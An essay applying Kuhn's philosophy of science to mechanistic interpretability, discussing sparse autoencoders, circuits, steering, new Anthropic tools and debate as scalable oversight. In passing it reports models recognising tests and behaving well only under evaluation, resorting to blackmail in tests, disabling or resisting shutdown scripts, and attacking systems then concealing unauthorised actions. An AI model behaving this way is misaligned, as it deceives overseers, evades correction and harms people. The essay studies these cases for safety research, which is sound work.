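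Adding one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to a circuit takes log₂ 144, or about 7.2 bits, to name the head. Suppose including it raises the probability the explanation gives to the model's answer by 1% on each sentence, which saves log₂ 1.01, or about 0.014 bits, per sentence. Over 100 sentences this saves only 1.4 bits, so the head should be left out, but over 1,000 sentences it saves 14 bits, so the head should be included. The break-even point is about 500 sentences, or more if the explanation also has to describe what the head does.

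Two researchers can accept the same standards and formula and still draw different circuits without either being mistaken, because one wants to explain a handful of prompts and the other a whole class of them. Kuhn thought shared values allow this kind of variation.

Compact proofs make explicit the trade-off between the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee. A researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every input proves the exact accuracy, but requires no understanding of how the network works. A proof based on an explanation can be much shorter, but its guarantee is weaker if the explanation leaves something out. Better explanations allow shorter proofs with stronger guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs the most promising way to evaluate explanations, but nobody yet knows how to get informative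 guarantees for much larger models.

### Several explanations for one network

Sometimes the standards don't favour any one explanation. A network with two neurons is enough to show this. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has to determine whether they differ:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network outputs "different" if h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than ½, and "same" otherwise. In an arithmetical explanation, the first neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and the second corrects the count when it reaches two. In a logical explanation, the first neuron signals that at least one input is 1, the second signals that both are, and the network outputs "different" when the first signal is present without the second.

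Researchers could try to decide between them by using activation patching. The table lists every combination of neuron values that patching can produce. Only the first three occur without it.

| h₁ | h₂ | Corrected count (h₁ − 2h₂) | At least one, but not both | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Same |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Different |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | No | Same |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes | Different |
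| 1 | 1 | −1 | No | Same |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | No | Same |

Both explanations predict the right answer every time. The arithmetical one has a slight advantage in explanatory faithfulness because the first neuron distinguishes one from two. But someone who prefers the logical one can reply that the network doesn't use the difference.

A network can also contain more than one circuit that performs the same task. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. If a larger network added this result to that of the first circuit, either circuit alone would give the correct answer for every input. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would detect that an explanation had left out one circuit, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the two readings of the other.

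Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that such cases are common in small networks. They trained networks on logical functions like this one and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass causal tests on the same network. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning the evidence does not single out one answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an example from ordinary research, in which two studies of the same model, one by Chughtai and colleagues, gave explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

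A later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), connects the problem with an embarrassing result in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Interpretability has similar false positives, including the convincing descriptions of features in random networks.

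Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives. This should remove many false positives, as better statistics did in the salmon study. Non-identifiability is harder to remove. The two-neuron network has only four inputs, and testing them again will not distinguish between the two explanations.

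Researchers could respond with stricter criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure. Researchers could instead accept an explanation that isn't unique as long as it lets them predict and control the network, which would make usefulness part of the standard.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework already includes usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness, meaning that an explanation should help with tasks it was not designed for. Researchers had mostly not tested sparse autoencoders this way. They had instead measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations with a given number of entries, and nobody knew how much accuracy was enough.

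In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether an autoencoder's dictionary entries could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. They had expected the entries to generalize well because each one should represent a meaningful concept. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new kinds of prompts. A single dictionary entry could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 entries fit the training data and worked on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the probe on new kinds. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

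Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested the same idea more broadly, on 113 classification datasets. They concentrated on four difficult conditions in which meaningful features might help: few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and a difference between the training data and the test data. In a well-designed comparison, they asked whether someone who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on held-out examples would benefit from having autoencoders among the options. Autoencoders did best on some datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement. In other uses that had looked promising, such as spotting mislabelled data, simpler methods did about as well.

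Both studies gave the probes labelled examples of the target concept. That removes the main advantage of an autoencoder, which needs no labels. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) draws the same distinction. The team still considered autoencoders powerful for discovering unexpected things in a model, such as features that represent whether it knows facts about a person, but recommended building a dataset to study something already identified. They also mentioned a counterexample in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, although not when the data was only in English.

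The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. They later felt that they had learned little in the first six months about whether the method could make any activation interpretable, because they were improving a measure whose meaning they didn't know. They learned far more from a few practical tests.

### The case for pragmatic interpretability

The DeepMind team once aimed at ambitious interpretability, the near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. They now favour pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers accept partial understanding and judge it by its use on safety tasks. Their overall aim is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, to go well.

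Google DeepMind recommends starting from a stepping-stone towards that aim, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Since nobody can study future models yet, researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in a current model. Success at a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress. They should try the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only when those fail. Google DeepMind also welcomes projects driven by curiosity, but suggests reviewing them after about two weeks and looking for an objective test of any findings.

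Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering. They took the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model worked:

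x′ = x − α(a₁ − a₂)

Here x is the original activation, a₁ comes from the prompt that suggests a test, a₂ comes from the contrasting prompt, and α sets the strength. The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when its awareness of being tested was partly suppressed.

Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this single subtraction. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless in this case.

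It is less certain that the 8% is accurate than that the 0% was misleading. Perhaps Sonnet 4.5 would never have misbehaved in real use, and the vector contained something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doesn't believe it. But the same post says that several other vectors stopped the model from talking about being tested without making it resort to blackmail in one of the tests. Those vectors may have suppressed only the talk and left the awareness, or the extra misbehaviour may be peculiar to the vectors that produced it. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know what the vectors do inside the model, and the example is supposed to show that they can do without that kind of understanding.

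A second example explains a model's behaviour without examining its internals. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and was told that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The DeepMind team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied.

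That explanation of what Gemini did is convincing and took little work to produce. But when Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tried the same clarification on some of OpenAI's Codex models, the models occasionally still resisted. The DeepMind team could only guess why because they had no access to those models' internals.

### The case for full understanding

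Leo Gao, first author on the OpenAI study of weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious aim four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

Gao compares understanding a network's mechanism to using a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer look inside a running program. Without one, programmers insert commands that print a few values, run the program again and guess, and they may need many attempts because each gives them little information. With a debugger, they often discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects understanding the mechanism to matter most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as when a model may either share its developers' goals or be scheming, which means only pretending to share them.

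He also argues that understanding lasts longer. AGI will probably be very different from current models, and someone who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. In a small example involving the Codex models, a remedy that always worked on one company's model failed on another's.

Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs good feedback, but he thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations, or scramble everything that a proposed circuit treats as irrelevant, and measure how much worse the model performs. On the strongest tests so far, every existing method scores zero. He takes this as good news because it leaves plenty of room to improve. But researchers have an incentive to avoid stricter tests, which make their results less impressive, so he wants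 the field to reward rigour enough to make up for that.

As evidence of progress, he contrasts the 26 attention heads of the drink circuit with the roughly half a dozen attention channels and neurons that explain tasks of similar complexity in his sparse models. The comparison favors the newer work because his team trained those models to be simple, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing model, GPT-2 small. Gao acknowledges the difference and thinks the techniques could be extended to existing models. He suggests a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as the next goal.

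One commenter on Gao's essay asked what full understanding would mean, since no person can hold all the details of a large model in mind. Answering a single question with certainty is hardly easier, because one would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If the goal is only to be more reliable than simple methods, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefit justifies pursuing it.

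Another commenter made what may be a better argument for ambition. If developers use a simple signal of bad behaviour to decide how to train their models, they encourage models that misbehave without producing the signal. Someone who understood the cause of the bad behaviour could correct it directly. This gives deep understanding a practical use that a proxy task on today's models could easily miss.

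### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had the most ambitious programme in the field. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, compared its goal to an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The main applications are monitoring models for misaligned intentions they don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

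One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This complicates DeepMind's advice from a year earlier, when reading the reasoning was the simplest method and explained Gemini's behaviour well. If that method becomes less reliable, even pragmatists will have more need for tools that examine a model's internals.

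The other main reason is that there are more incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

A method from May 2026 shows what kind of explanation researchers value in these investigations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The two copies are trained together, with accurate reconstruction as the only goal. Kantamneni, whose earlier study had found little use for sparse autoencoders, was by then at Anthropic. The team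 used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

Such descriptions are far easier to read than a list of dictionary entries, but by stricter standards they are weak explanations. They cover what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it or what happens next, and the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. They also ran what DeepMind's team would call a proxy task, in which AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents equipped with the descriptions did better than those using other tools.

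Anthropic hasn't dropped the older tools. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* include a new type of sparse autoencoder and call the method valuable. Elsewhere, the ambitious aim of understanding whole networks is doing rather well, and Cammarata is more hopeful about it than he has been for years.

### Different weights or different aims

Kuhn expected scientists to share values but apply them differently, and much of this dispute fits his description. Both sides want accurate predictions, test them by intervention and worry about fooling themselves. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants only a marginal shift. The commenter who doubted that full understanding was possible still wanted people to pursue most of the ambitious projects. Kuhn thought such differences benefit a field, and they will here if the pragmatists are wrong about how long today's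 methods will last, because other researchers will have ignored their advice.

But Kuhn's values are standards for judging theories, and a steering vector is not a theory. The DeepMind team say their new programme is not mechanistic interpretability. They used to want work that looked inside models in order to understand them. Now they accept work that either looks inside a model or aims to understand it, which includes steering a model without understanding it and explaining a model from its written reasoning alone. Einstein and Bohr disagreed about how much inconsistency to tolerate, but both wanted a theory of the atom, whereas someone who steers Sonnet 4.5 and someone who maps a nine-connection circuit for quotation marks are trying to produce different kinds of things.

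Gao and the DeepMind team could probably agree that the steering worked and that the circuit is correct. They would still disagree about whether each project was worth doing. Kuhn wrote in 1962 that scientists, unlike engineers and many doctors, need not choose problems because the problems urgently need solving, and he thought this freedom helped to explain why the sciences progress so fast. A commenter on DeepMind's post made a similar point by asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before they had thought of them.

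By this standard the split is over what the field is for. It is shallower than it could be, because Gao and the DeepMind team both want advanced AI to be safe and differ mainly in their forecasts. The DeepMind team want results within about ten years, give special weight to the possibility of AGI within two to five years, and expect the first dangerous systems to resemble today's. Gao expects AGI to look very different. Events could prove either forecast wrong, so the disagreement is not purely one of taste.

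The pragmatists have also given the field some of the independent checks that the formula for features lacks. Google DeepMind insists that researchers validate their findings in terms that don't depend on interpretability's own concepts. For example, researchers can test whether a classifier catches harmful prompts, or whether an auditor finds a hidden goal, without relying on any definition of a feature. Such practical tests can expose a method that only seems to work, but determining which of two equally useful explanations is true still requires the stricter standards.

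## Whether the field has a paradigm of its own

Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability has a paradigm, as they do about what it is for. Bereska and Gavves, like many others, call it pre-paradigmatic. Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that it was never pre-paradigmatic. In his view, it took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from two older fields: computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information, and connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units.

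### The inheritance from neuroscience

Sharkey's list of inherited concepts starts with the idea that networks represent things. In his account, a representation can extend over many neurons, several representations can share the same neurons and add up (he cites work from 1990), and abstract representations build on simpler ones. If he is right, the formula for features and much of the circuit picture are older than mechanistic interpretability.

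The methods have older counterparts too:

| Brain research | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Find out which sights make a neuron respond, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959 | Collect the inputs that activate a neuron or dictionary entry most strongly |
| Burn, cool or stimulate part of a brain | Switch off, patch or steer activations |
| Sparse coding, from 1996 | Sparse autoencoders |

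Both fields also accept the same kind of result as a contribution. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

Sharkey regrets that mechanistic interpretability inherited its framework from computational neuroscience, which has not made much progress. He blames this on how hard brains are to study. Adam Shai, who commented on the post, suspects that the framework itself is wrong, because it has not taken researchers very far with artificial networks either, and those have been easy to experiment on for years. He calls this weak evidence, but his suspicion has some support from outside the field. When neuroscientists tried their usual methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, the methods failed to reveal how it works.

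Within this inherited paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves", or small paradigms. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied image-recognition networks. Many colleagues doubted that these networks had any interpretable structure, so it was enough to find some. Polysemantic neurons ended this wave. In the second, which began in 2022 with the toy model of superposition, researchers used sparse dictionaries to deal with these neurons.

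Sharkey thinks the dictionary wave entered a crisis in 2025. He lists anomalies such as feature absorption, features that need several dimensions, and the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature". He believes the final trigger was Google DeepMind's finding that dictionary entries were worse than an ordinary probe at detecting harmful prompts. He hopes parameter decomposition, which his own team works on, will lead to a third wave. This method treats mechanisms instead of features as the basic units.

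Shai doubted that this would change much. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in some of Sharkey's paragraphs and got an equally plausible case for what the field was already doing. Sharkey replied that he had never called parameter decomposition a new wave, and that a method designed to solve the old wave's anomalies would naturally resemble the old wave's methods. That defence is reasonable, but it also makes "crisis" seem too strong a word.

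### A paradigm, a good paradigm and a relevant one

In 2024, another interpretability researcher rated three candidate paradigms from 0 to 5 on how well the evidence supports them, how generally they apply, and how easily others can build on them.

| Candidate | Evidence | Generality | Ease of building on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformer circuits | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
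| Superposition | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The mathematical framework's strength is that it follows from how transformers work, but it describes a model at too low a level, much as a complete account of an animal's chemistry would be the wrong level for finding out whether the animal has goals. Critics of the linear representation hypothesis complain that it explains successes afterwards but seldom predicts them. The evidence for superposition also fits other explanations. For example, a dictionary trained on descriptions of animals might learn one entry for snakes and another for giraffes, and look interpretable, even though the network actually represents leg length and tail length.

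The complaint about prediction still holds, but some of these scores are out of date. A 3 for the evidence on superposition looks high now that Cammarata has withdrawn the original examples. A 2 for building on the linear representation hypothesis looks low, given how many papers now rely on it.

None of this contradicts Sharkey, who says a paradigm can exist even when people are unhappy with it. Kuhn also didn't require a paradigm to be well supported, as the chemists' dispute about atoms shows.

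TsviBT, another commenter, asked what word Sharkey would offer instead to people who call the field pre-paradigmatic. TsviBT thought they mean that it has no good and relevant paradigm that would let them start work on the parts that really matter, and wanted a single word for this because such fields share features that affect how people should do research in them. Shai also suspected that most people mean something like this, and asked what difference it would make to an ordinary researcher whether the field has a paradigm. Sharkey admitted that it would not make much difference. He used to think that interpretability researchers should know more neuroscience, but he now believes it would have saved them only a little time.

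TsviBT's "good" is close to Kuhn's later idea of a mature matrix. But "relevant" adds a requirement, because Kuhn thought a paradigm could work very well while keeping a community away from socially important problems. Mechanistic interpretability could meet Kuhn's standard for a mature matrix but fail TsviBT's if the puzzles its researchers solve have little to do with whether AI systems are safe.

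### Borrowed concepts and home-grown exemplars

A field can borrow from other fields and still have its own disciplinary matrix. Bernoulli treated water as a collection of pendulums, yet the study of fluids had exemplars of its own. Kuhn advised starting from the community and asking what its members share.

By that measure, interpretability researchers are not neuroscientists. Newcomers rebuild induction heads and the drink circuit, not Hubel and Wiesel's experiments, and Sharkey himself is surprised at how few neuroscientists have joined the field. His history of the first wave also supports this view. Neuroscientists had known since perhaps 1998 about neurons with several meanings, under the name "mixed selectivity". If interpretability researchers had worked within the neuroscientists' matrix, they would have expected such neurons in artificial networks, but the discovery threw them into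 a crisis. Sharkey calls this a "curious deviation", but a simpler explanation is that they belonged to a different community.

Much of what they share today has no equivalent in brain research. They can change one number in a network and rerun it on the same sentence, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Anyone with a copy of a network can also read its weights exactly, whereas neuroscientists rarely study the strengths of connections, which Sharkey attributes to the difficulty of measuring them. The division of an attention head into QK and OV circuits comes from the mathematics of transformers. So the field inherited its formula and general picture but produced its own exemplars. Since exemplars do most to distinguish one community from another, the matrix counts as the field's own.

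Inheriting a matrix from computational neuroscience does less to show that mechanistic interpretability has a mature one than Sharkey suggests. He argues that the field isn't pre-paradigmatic because computational neuroscience isn't, but a matrix that has produced little progress in one field may do no better in another.

He also concedes that someone who regards mechanistic interpretability as part of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic, because its researchers have had to fight for recognition there and for an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices. He considers both views legitimate and the choice between them subjective. Kuhn's question is less subjective, because whether researchers share formulas, pictures and solved problems is a fact about them, whichever parent field a historian prefers.

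### One label for two communities

The history of mechanistic interpretability also involves a third field, language processing. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that Chris Olah coined the term in 2020, when he worked on image recognition, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. The distinction was useful and new in image recognition, but researchers in language processing had been examining the insides of their models since at least 2016. In 2018 they started a workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, which quickly became very popular.

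The circuit researchers turned to language models in 2021, mostly without contacting the people who already studied these models. Until mid-2023 they published largely on blogs and forums, and some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many academics didn't know the newer community existed.

As a result, people use "mechanistic" in four ways. It can mean a causal account of how a network gets from input to output, any study of a network's insides, any work by the newer community, or all interpretability research. This became confusing. In his guide to the field, for example, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but not the study he credited with the technique.

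The separation also hurt the research. In 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues' 2025 result about autoencoders on random networks is closely related to this earlier warning.

The academics and the newcomers were two communities by Kuhn's criteria, at least until 2023, but it is hard to find a separate disciplinary matrix for each. Both looked for directions in a model's activations, intervened on activations, and argued about whether a correlation shows that the model uses the information they found. Steering vectors owe as much to the word arithmetic of 2013, which came from natural language processing, as to neuroscience. The academics were more interested in linguistics and in automata, the simple abstract machines of computer science, while the newcomers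 preferred to study circuits and how abilities develop during training. Their motives also differed, since many of the newcomers were worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

The communities have since moved closer together. Academics adopted the "mechanistic" label, partly because students and funders liked it, and the newcomers began to publish at conferences. By 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop was running a competition to find circuits. The communities are therefore better described as loosely sharing one disciplinary matrix than as having separate ones.

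### What a crisis would prove

A real crisis would support Sharkey's main claim, because only a community that has a matrix can lose confidence in it. But arguments about fundamentals are also typical of a field that has never settled them. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that research in a crisis closely resembles research before a first paradigm, except that the disagreement is narrower and more clearly defined. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether the field was doing normal science before the trouble began.

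Among sparse autoencoders there was, and a problem called shrinkage is a good example. The sparsity penalty makes an autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are present. If a single feature is present at strength a, the autoencoder chooses the strength z that minimizes

(a − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a strength of 3 becomes 2.95, which hardly matters, but a strength of 0.1 is halved to 0.05. Researchers described the problem in 2024, and several groups proposed designs to fix it within the year. They didn't need to agree on what features really are, because everyone could see what would count as a solution.

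The later disputes are instead about what a feature is, whether researchers need dictionaries at all, and whether trying to understand a whole network is worthwhile. Kuhn counted a turn to philosophy among the symptoms of crisis, and in 2025 Iwan Williams and colleagues argued that mechanistic interpretability needs help from philosophy to clarify its concepts.

Even so, the disagreement is fairly narrow. People who prefer neurons, dictionaries or weight components all work with directions and test their claims by intervening. Not everyone has lost confidence in dictionaries, either. Researchers at Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. This is consistent with Sharkey's view, since he doesn't think a crisis requires everyone to be unhappy. The evidence fits a loss of confidence in one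 method better than in the whole matrix, though either would imply that the field had an established approach.

### Activations put into words

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues still described their team's approach at Anthropic as finding features and then tracing the circuits that connect them. Two tools that the company published in 2026 depart from this approach. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs have been very informative but "don't speak for themselves".

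In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model (the verbalizer) describes an activation h in words, and another (the reconstructor) turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how well ĥ matches h as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

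A high score doesn't require readable English, since in some early runs the score rose while the text degenerated into gibberish. The team therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and then trained them to reconstruct activations, which raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French hardly lowered the scores, so there was little sign that the descriptions carried information in a hidden code.

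The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the answer began, sometimes before anything in the prompt suggested it. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

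In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

Such checks are necessary because the descriptions contain many false details, and further training did not make them more accurate. For a passage about Korean history, for instance, the description included the name of a historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes and claims that recur over several tokens. They call the verbalizer a "non-mechanistic" method because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase, and because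 the verbalizer might add its own inferences.

The formula for features plays no part in any of this, yet it returns as soon as the team wants to test a description. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference Δ between the two results to the original activation:

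h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

This is ordinary steering along a direction, where α sets the strength. It worked about half the time, and the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

### The Jacobian lens

The other tool stays closer to the older approach. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. If someone changes an activation slightly at one layer, the final layer changes too, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that records these rates of change. The researchers average it over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for each layer, and then compute a score for every token in the vocabulary:

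scores = W norm(Jh)

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of its activations, and W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activation into scores for the next token. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and so relies on every layer representing words the same way the last layer does.

Averaging reduces effects that depend on one context. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "soccer" by 2 in each of four texts, while a push in another direction raises it by 4 in one text and by 0 in the other three. The averages are 2 and 1, so the lens associates "soccer" more strongly with the first direction.

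When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the sentence.

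These lens directions make up only a small part of what a model represents. For many concepts, the researchers split the activation pattern into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 6 to 7% of the pattern's variation. But swapping in another concept's lens part brought that concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

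The researchers compare the lens part to the "global workspace" in neuroscience, the theory that information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The comparison supports Sharkey, since interpretability researchers were evidently still borrowing from neuroscience in 2026.

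The lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, and its output for roughly the first third of a model is mostly noise. Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced some of the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B. Others found that the older logit lens did better than this one on GPT-2, at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. GPT-2 is far weaker than the models in the original study, so it may have less of this structure.

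The Jacobian lens extends the disciplinary matrix but still fits within it. The researchers describe the relevant part of an activation as a sum of a few directions, usually no more than 25, each with a strength of zero or more. This is the same formula used for features, with the model's vocabulary as the dictionary. They add that if the superposition hypothesis is correct, the lens directions are a subset of the model's features. The lens leaves out circuits, but so does a sparse autoencoder on its own.

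Natural language autoencoders go further, because they describe an activation with a paragraph instead of a sum of directions, but so far researchers use them alongside the older tools. Neuronpedia (2026), the website where people build attribution graphs, added natural language autoencoders in May and the Jacobian lens in July. Between those releases, it added more sparse autoencoders and a way to browse 36,000 attention heads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

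Their more radical long-term hope is for language models that could answer any question about an activation, including what a patching experiment would show, without anyone running the experiment. Researchers who relied on such answers would no longer need to find circuits themselves, and newcomers would have little reason to learn how.

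## A matrix in a subfield, and what it means for unifying alignment

On Kuhn's account, a subfield can have a disciplinary matrix even if the field around it has none, because scientists form communities at several levels. In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn starts with the community of all natural scientists. Within it are physicists, chemists and zoologists, then smaller groups such as organic chemists and radio astronomers, and finally specialties of perhaps a hundred people. A scientist can belong to several of these groups. Kuhn considered the specialties the units that produce and validate scientific knowledge, and he thought a revolution could involve fewer than twenty-five people.

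He also warned against assuming that every subject has its own community. Until about 1920, no single community was responsible for the theory of matter. Many groups of specialists used theories of matter as tools, sometimes choosing different ones and criticizing each other's choices. Alignment may also be a subject that several communities work on, each with its own training and standards.

### Specialties with and without a shared base

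In Kuhn's example, solid-state and field physicists share the Schrödinger equation but learn different applications of it. He knew this division from his own training. The historian of physics Peter Galison writes in *Practice All the Way Down* that Kuhn's doctoral research improved a method for calculating the properties of metals. His improvement changed one calculated radius for lithium from 2.87 to 2.84 atomic units. Meanwhile, Julian Schwinger was working on quantum field theory, using mathematics far more advanced than Kuhn needed.

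Physicists learn shared equations before they specialize, so each specialty refines a matrix that already exists. Alignment would be the reverse, with formulas and solved problems in one specialty but no common base for the field. Most alignment researchers use the methods of machine learning, such as loss functions and benchmarks, but so do people who only want to make models more capable. Beyond those methods, alignment researchers mostly share a goal.

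Physics offers some hope that a field can come together from its parts. Kuhn says there was no physics community until the middle of the nineteenth century, when parts of two older communities, mathematics and experimental natural philosophy, merged. But mathematicians had worked from firm paradigms since antiquity, and biochemistry, which Kuhn says also arose by recombination, drew on specialties that had already matured. Alignment has at most one specialty close to maturity, and whether it has even one depends on how mechanistic interpretability compares with the others.

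### Debate

Debate is a proposal for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people can't check directly. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced it in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won.

An example shows why this might work. Suppose one system claims to know the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The opponent disputes the total. The first system must then state the sum of each half, and the opponent picks the half it considers wrong. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds a single number remains for the judge to look up.

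Debate researchers have a theorem that generalizes this example. If both sides play as well as possible, a judge with limited time can settle any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, however long the computer would need. If only one system argues, the judge can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Everyone accepts the theorem, but people disagree about whether real debates resemble the ones it describes. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which a dishonest speaker made an argument so long and tangled that the honest speaker couldn't find the mistake in it, despite knowing there was one. Researchers have since changed the rules to deal with this problem, as Kuhn would expect of people solving puzzles.

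The guiding model is a game between equally strong players, and the most important assumption is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Researchers value accurate verdicts and measure how much a debate improves the judge's accuracy. They also have a few exemplars. In the original paper, a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. In a 2024 experiment, debaters argued about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 60% without any help. Results are more mixed when the debaters have no hidden text to quote from.

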